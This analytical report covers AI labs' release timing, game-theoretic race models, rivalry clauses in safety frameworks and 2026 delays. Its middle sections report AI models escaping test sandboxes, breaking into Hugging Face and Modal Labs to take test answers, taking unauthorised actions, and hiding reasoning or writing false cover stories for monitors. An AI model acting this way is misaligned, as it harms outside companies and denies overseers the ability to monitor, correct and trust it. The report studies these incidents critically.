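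OpenAI went from releasing a flagship every 86 days on average between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1 to about every 40 days from then until GPT-5.5. The later average is 54 days if GPT-5.3-Codex is excluded as a specialist model. Anthropic's pace hardly changed, averaging 72 days over its first three intervals and 66 over the next three. Google released too few flagships to show a trend.

Competition or faster research could explain why OpenAI began releasing models more often. The version numbers also suggest that it had started to release its progress in smaller steps, which would make releases more frequent even if its research had not sped up.

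### Clustering and chance

Close dates prove little when launches are frequent. Suppose a lab's rivals make 20 launches a year at random. A given date is within three days of one if at least one falls in the seven-day window centred on it. On average that window holds 20 × 7/365 launches, or 140/365, so the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−140/365) ≈ 32%

If we count every minor model and update, chance alone will make almost a third of a lab's launches look like responses to a rival.

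Flagship releases are rarer, so coincidences between them are more informative. In the year to 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released six flagships each and Google released three. Those 15 releases form 72 pairs from different companies. Two random dates in a year have a probability of about 7/365 of falling within three days of each other, so random dates would produce an average of 1.4 close pairs. The table has three, in February 2025, August 2025 and February 2026. If the dates were random and the pairs roughly independent, three or more would occur about 16% of the time. Five pairs fall within a week of each other, compared with an average of three for random dates. Under the same assumptions, five or more would occur about 18% of the time.

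This hints at clustering but falls well short of proof. The period also ends on the day of the most striking coincidence. Without that day's two releases, there are two close pairs, compared with about one expected by chance. Launch dates aren't random either, since companies avoid weekends and holidays and plan around the same conferences.

The test can also miss real competition, because a rival can shift a launch by weeks without making the two dates coincide. GPT-5.2 has the most evidence that a rival affected its release date, but it counts as unconnected because it came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

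### A model of the race

Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how far competition would push labs to neglect safety. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

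A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't mind losing, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an additional risk of *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and loss are equal, which gives

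s = µ / (en)

or full safety if the result is above 1. With three teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If a fourth team joins, the risk rises to 62.5%. If the three original teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this example. The risk is 62.5% if each team knows only its own capability, and 63% if every team knows everyone's. When capabilities are known to all, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so the danger is greatest when the top two teams are equally capable.

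This matches some of what insiders described. Training a model takes months, so cutting a week of testing gains a lab little unless its rivals are so close that a week can decide which lab is first.

Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for product launches, though. The model has one race and one prize, whereas GPT-5 led for about four months at most and OpenAI soon had other chances to win customers back. Losing a round therefore hurts a lab less than it would in the model, which should make labs more careful. But the winning team in the model bears the full harm of any disaster it causes. If criminals use a carelessly released AI model to rob strangers, the lab bears only part of the damage, which should make it less careful.

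The teams also choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. In their model, two firms continually adjust their speed, while the level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm passes that level, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is high, racing can't last but restraint can, with the leader pausing until the safe level catches up. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

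Fudenberg and Koh also find that openness about internal models helps sustain restraint, whereas in the older analysis knowledge of rivals' abilities usually hurts. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, one can build up a large lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ depending on whether a lab can still change course after it learns how far along its rivals are. Real labs can, but they mostly learn about one another's progress from launches, which may come long after a model is finished.

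Experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind that built up a private risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%. Their choices depended on their appetite for risk, but also on how they had started, what their opponent did and fear of falling behind. Because the experiment varied only the maximum risk and kept the competition the same, it can't show directly that weaker competition would have led people to choose safe development more often.

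Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect for AI labs. The paper considers the period between a model that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, this period lasts 18 months when three labs compete and 69 months when a rule binds them all. But the 18 months come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose the research effort the scenario assumes. The result therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that speed, but not whether it is that strong.

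One lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab, because its rivals only partly slow down in response. For the same reason, a delay hurts a lab much more when it waits alone than when its rivals wait too.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Labs have written this asymmetry into their safety frameworks. On 15 April 2025, days after the report about shorter tests, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release raises the danger to the world whatever OpenAI does, and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve.

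OpenAI can use this clause only if it rigorously confirms that the rival's release has happened and judges that a change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, introduces the clause with the words "we may adjust our requirements", which critics singled out.

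Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, governs labs' decisions. Others welcomed the update, including Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, though he objected that OpenAI no longer promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models. OpenAI kept that test for models whose weights it intends to publish, and carried it out on gpt-oss four months later.

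The conditions partly address the criticism, since OpenAI can't lower its safeguards to a careless rival's level. But it only has to stay slightly above that level, and it decides for itself whether the overall risk has grown. If every lab adopted the same clause, the least careful lab with a strong model would largely determine the standard for all of them. The requirement to announce a change is the most valuable condition, because outsiders can check it. The clause also doesn't permit rushing tests to meet a launch date, so it wouldn't have excused squeezing safety tests into a week before GPT-4o's launch.

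In late February 2026, Anthropic changed its promise to delay developing or releasing models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new wording, it would delay them "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stops alone, labs with weaker protections will set the pace.

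OpenAI's exception applies when a rival has released something dangerous without proper safeguards, which the public can usually see. Anthropic's applies when a rival has come close in capability, however careful that rival is, and it depends on what Anthropic believes about models it may never have seen, so Anthropic's promise is looser. The promise also requires restraint when waiting would hurt Anthropic's competitive position least, because a lab with a large lead can wait and still be first.

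Tegmark blamed the labs for the competitive pressure they now cite. He told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a fair point about the industry, though Anthropic later backed mandatory testing that OpenAI did not support.

Anthropic's conduct that spring was consistent with the new wording. It withheld Mythos Preview while it had a clear lead in hacking, though not because its framework required it to, and sold Fable 5 after OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on the market. A lab sincerely following such a policy would have acted this way, but the policy also allows a lab to start selling at about the time it would begin losing customers by waiting longer.

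### Does China set the pace?

The argument for speed that most closely joins commercial and security interests is that American labs can't slow down because Chinese labs won't. Fudenberg and Koh cite Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that if one side slows down, a rival will press ahead, and they think their model might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the argument is right, a lab that hurries to win customers also keeps the United States ahead.

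Competition with China is a stronger argument for fast research than for fast releases. If a lab finishes a model in March and starts selling it in April, the lab has the model from March, and the American government could too. The delay doesn't give China an extra month of progress, and it may even slow Chinese labs that distil American models.

Early sales help the American side indirectly, because revenue pays for chips and research and foreign customers kept waiting may choose a Chinese model. Both effects build up over months, so a week or two of extra testing would hardly change them or use up a lead of several months.

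The launches also fit commercial rivalry better than a national security motive. Google reacted to OpenAI in 2022, OpenAI reacted to Google in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic competed for the same programmers in February 2026. DeepSeek's R1 was the only Chinese model in the six episodes, and three days before it came out, OpenAI had already announced when it would release what appeared to be its reply.

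## Models delayed or kept internal in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training some of their models for days or weeks, and OpenAI cancelled a release it had planned for October. Rivals kept launching new models, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. Waiting at such a time should cost a lab money, so these delays might show that a lab cares about something besides revenue.

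| Lab and date (2026) | What it held back | Length of the delay | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | A research prototype that had hacked another company | OpenAI never meant to release it | The model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | The model's behaviour |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | The model's behaviour |
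| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | The model's behaviour |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra | A successor came out in November | The model's behaviour, which also made it a worse product |
| Anthropic, before late October | First stage of training for a new base model | More than a month | Theft of weights, which threatens both national security and the business |

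None of these delays came from the government, unlike the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June.

### Models that broke out of their tests

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype in a closed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen login details and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the models also hacked a second company, Modal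 Labs.

Sam Altman said at the end of July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a hacking test by Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

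OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blamed reinforcement learning, because a model rewarded for a good score may learn to get it by cheating. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents were trying to get a higher score, not carrying out a longer-term scheme. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had assumed it was in a simulation and continued to believe this even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, which Anthropic called "motivated reasoning".

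A company that cared only about profit would probably have paused for a while too. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order like the one in June. Training that rewards cheating also produces models that give customers unfinished work that looks finished. Neither company took a product off sale during its pause, and by 19 September OpenAI had launched a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

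OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October is better evidence of caution. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, even though this was a much smaller incident than the break-in at Hugging Face. It described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. The incident also shows that the measures OpenAI took in August had not fully worked. Those measures included monitoring meant to alert its security staff within 30 minutes and to halt the model automatically if they couldn't resolve the problem in that time. After the pause, OpenAI cut off all live internet access from frontier training.

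Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It probably built fewer new features as a result, though those engineers would be protecting the company's most valuable property.

OpenAI's safety framework has a top risk level, "Critical", at which the company has promised to stop development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Nolan that the Hugging Face episode might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. If it had, a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training would have been a weak way to keep that promise unless the new controls were good enough by the end of the pause, and the September incident suggests they weren't.

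Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. As long as each lab decides for itself when to stop and when it has done enough, outsiders can't easily tell a costly pause from a routine interruption.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

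OpenAI shelved a model at an awkward time, when its competitors were releasing new ones. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) cited three people who said that Anthropic was considering launching a model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after the news that it had shelved that model's predecessor.

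The delay probably cost OpenAI less than these dates suggest. It was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which was new and had impressed customers, and the version number suggests that GPT-6.1 was an improvement on that model rather than a new generation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to hold GPT-6.1 back, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a bad product, especially for a business that lets it work unsupervised.

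But labs have released models with known problems of this kind, as Meta did with Muse Spark in April. In 2024, OpenAI itself set the launch date for GPT-4o before safety testing began. With GPT-6.1, it based its release decision on the test results and gave a reason that was embarrassing for a company seeking investors.

GPT-6.2 would be the best check on the reason OpenAI gave. If it did clearly better than GPT-6.1 on the same alignment tests, OpenAI used the extra weeks to fix the problem it had named. A similar score would suggest that OpenAI had changed its standard, or that competitors' launches had made it less willing to wait. OpenAI says it now requires a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough) and a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and then to release. It says these requirements are slowing its releases.

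### What waiting costs Anthropic

Anthropic had to disclose its finances because it planned to sell shares. It made its prospectus public on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI had not published comparable accounts. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges.

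| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic attributed its $567 million third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Safety delays did not cause the loss. The summer training pause fell mostly or entirely within the quarter, but any lost sales would show up later,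 when the delayed models reached customers.

The slower growth suggests that customers notice when a rival has a better model. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled because people disliked several versions of Opus, Fable had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Under those conditions, Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI if it released a model late.

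The third-quarter figures allow a rough estimate of what a four-week delay would cost. Suppose first that the delay only takes away sales of a model like Fable, which according to an analyst's August estimate brought in 11% of revenue. Anthropic earned about $5.2 billion in an average four weeks of the quarter, so it would lose about $570 million. Now suppose that all of Anthropic's growth depends on new models, and that the delay pushes the whole growth curve back by four weeks. Revenue grew by a factor of 1.467 over the quarter's 13 weeks, so the loss would be

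$17.0 billion × (1 − 1.467^(−4/13)) ≈ $1.9 billion

This second assumption overstates the loss, because existing customers would have kept increasing their use of older models. But neither estimate includes customers who switch permanently to a rival. The lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, since Anthropic was renting extra chips at high prices to meet demand.

Anthropic could afford to lose $1.9 billion. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover its operating expenses for about two years at the third-quarter rate. The loss would have been 1.3% of that amount. But Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it has to keep growing quickly to pay for it. A one-month delay would do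 little harm to this plan, but a policy of waiting whenever a model looked dangerous could make the plan impossible to carry out.

Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to release a model sooner. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not really a safety body. The decision to delay a model therefore rests mostly with the founders. They can put safety ahead of revenue, so it is harder for them to blame investors if they don't.

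By the estimates above, the delay of more than a month to protect weights from theft might eventually cost Anthropic between several hundred million and a couple of billion dollars in revenue. That could be more than it gave up by banning Chinese-owned customers, though unlike the ban, the delay also protected its business.

Anthropic was less willing to promise investors that it would slow down for safety. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company would let outside evaluators work inside the lab but would not adopt any other part of "pacing the frontier" by itself. In February, Anthropic loosened its promise to delay dangerous models and introduced published safety goals on which it grades itself, according to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competitors as the reason for the change.

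### Using a model without selling it

A lab can also decide never to sell a model and use it only internally. It gives up revenue, possibly a lot of it, but can still use the model for its own coding and research. In June, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. An internal model can also bring a company prestige. By autumn, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

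A lab can sell a model and use it for research at the same time, so research use alone doesn't explain why a lab would refuse to sell. It does give the lab a reason if chips are short, or if selling the model would help rivals distil it or do their own research. Anthropic's bill for short-term compute shows that the company was short of chips in 2026.

Suppose a lab has enough spare chips either to serve a new model, earning $100 million a week, or to use it for research. Having the next model a week earlier is worth $200 million. (These figures are invented.) If four weeks of research use bring the next model forward by one week, the research is worth $50 million a week, and the lab does better by selling access. If the model is a much better researcher and four weeks bring the next one forward by three, the research is worth $150 million a week, and the lab does better by keeping the model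 internal. A lab interested only in profit therefore has more reason to withhold models as they get better at AI research. A lab worried about safety would too, because the same improvement makes them more dangerous.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this choice may come soon. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement), and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November amendment that it might "imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules, so Anthropic is telling investors that it needs its models to speed up research even though a large speed-up counts as a danger under its own framework.

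Keeping a model internal also does little to prevent misbehaviour. The prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was an internal model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. In a passage Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. A lab that withholds a model because of its behaviour should therefore also restrict its own staff's use of it.

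OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and removed it from research access just after it was involved in the break-in. OpenAI gave up the prototype's research value as well as any sales, so a wish to keep a useful tool from competitors can't explain the decision. But Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, so OpenAI's lawyers might have insisted on the same steps.

By November many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted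 the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

The sources were anonymous and Axios did not publish the test results, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. But their account is more credible because there were many of them, and because employees of companies preparing to sell shares usually have a financial interest in a good launch. It also fits Anthropic's statement to investors that its models were getting better at evading safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their objectives.

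The main technical worry was that the tests were becoming less reliable. Labs often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a lab delays such a model until it passes alignment tests, a pass could mean either that the lab has fixed the model or that the model has learned to recognise the tests. This also weakens the check on GPT-6.2 described above.

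OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited the delayed training of its base model. That delay concerned theft, though, while the employees were mostly worried about control.

Both companies released new flagships that November, so staff doubts affected only the models beyond them. One proposal in the debate was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. That might be safer, because the lab would control what the model did. It would also be good business, because the lab could charge for results that nobody else can produce and competitors would have much less output to copy. Labs now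 appear to sacrifice sales when they keep a model internal, but that loss may largely disappear if they move in this direction.

### Asking everyone to wait

In 2026 the labs' leaders began openly asking for a slowdown that would apply to all of them, which would disadvantage each lab much less than slowing down alone. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development, a few days after it confidentially filed to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

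The idea spread to its competitors after the break-in at Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed it, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, mainly because AI systems might start designing their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

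The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the companies gave up nothing by signing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The statement is still useful evidence of what the labs believe about competition. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone, and a company would be unlikely to say that if it wanted customers to think rivals did not affect its safety decisions.

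In September, Amodei went further and published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. Within weeks, The Straits Times reported that Anthropic might launch a model to catch up with OpenAI. Such a launch would be consistent with the essay if Amodei believes, as Anthropic has said, that a slowdown works only when everyone joins. But Anthropic had not yet given up a launch to support a slowdown, so the essay is weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice.

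American antitrust law was one obstacle to a joint delay, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety and pacing. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

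The subscribers had identified a real conflict of interest. If all the leading labs wait a month, each can sell its current model at a good price for another month, and customers get better models later. Companies that wanted to form a cartel could use safety as an excuse. However, supporting a slowdown in public is different from agreeing to one, and the labs being sued kept releasing models through the autumn. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

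A waiver would be easier to justify if it let labs share test results and agree on safety standards, but not set prices or divide up customers. An agreement that delayed only models that failed an independent test would also be hard to turn into a cartel, because any lab whose model passed could launch it. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, as a sincere lab would, but a cautious lawyer would probably have advised any company to do the same.

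On 29 September the labs and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

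These deadlines do not require any lab to delay a model, so a lab that waits alone is still at the same disadvantage. They could make a later agreement easier to enforce, since a lab is more likely to hold back if an auditor can confirm that its rivals are doing the same. The government also has economic reasons not to go further. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and both labs and officials feared that slowing down would help China. For now, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.
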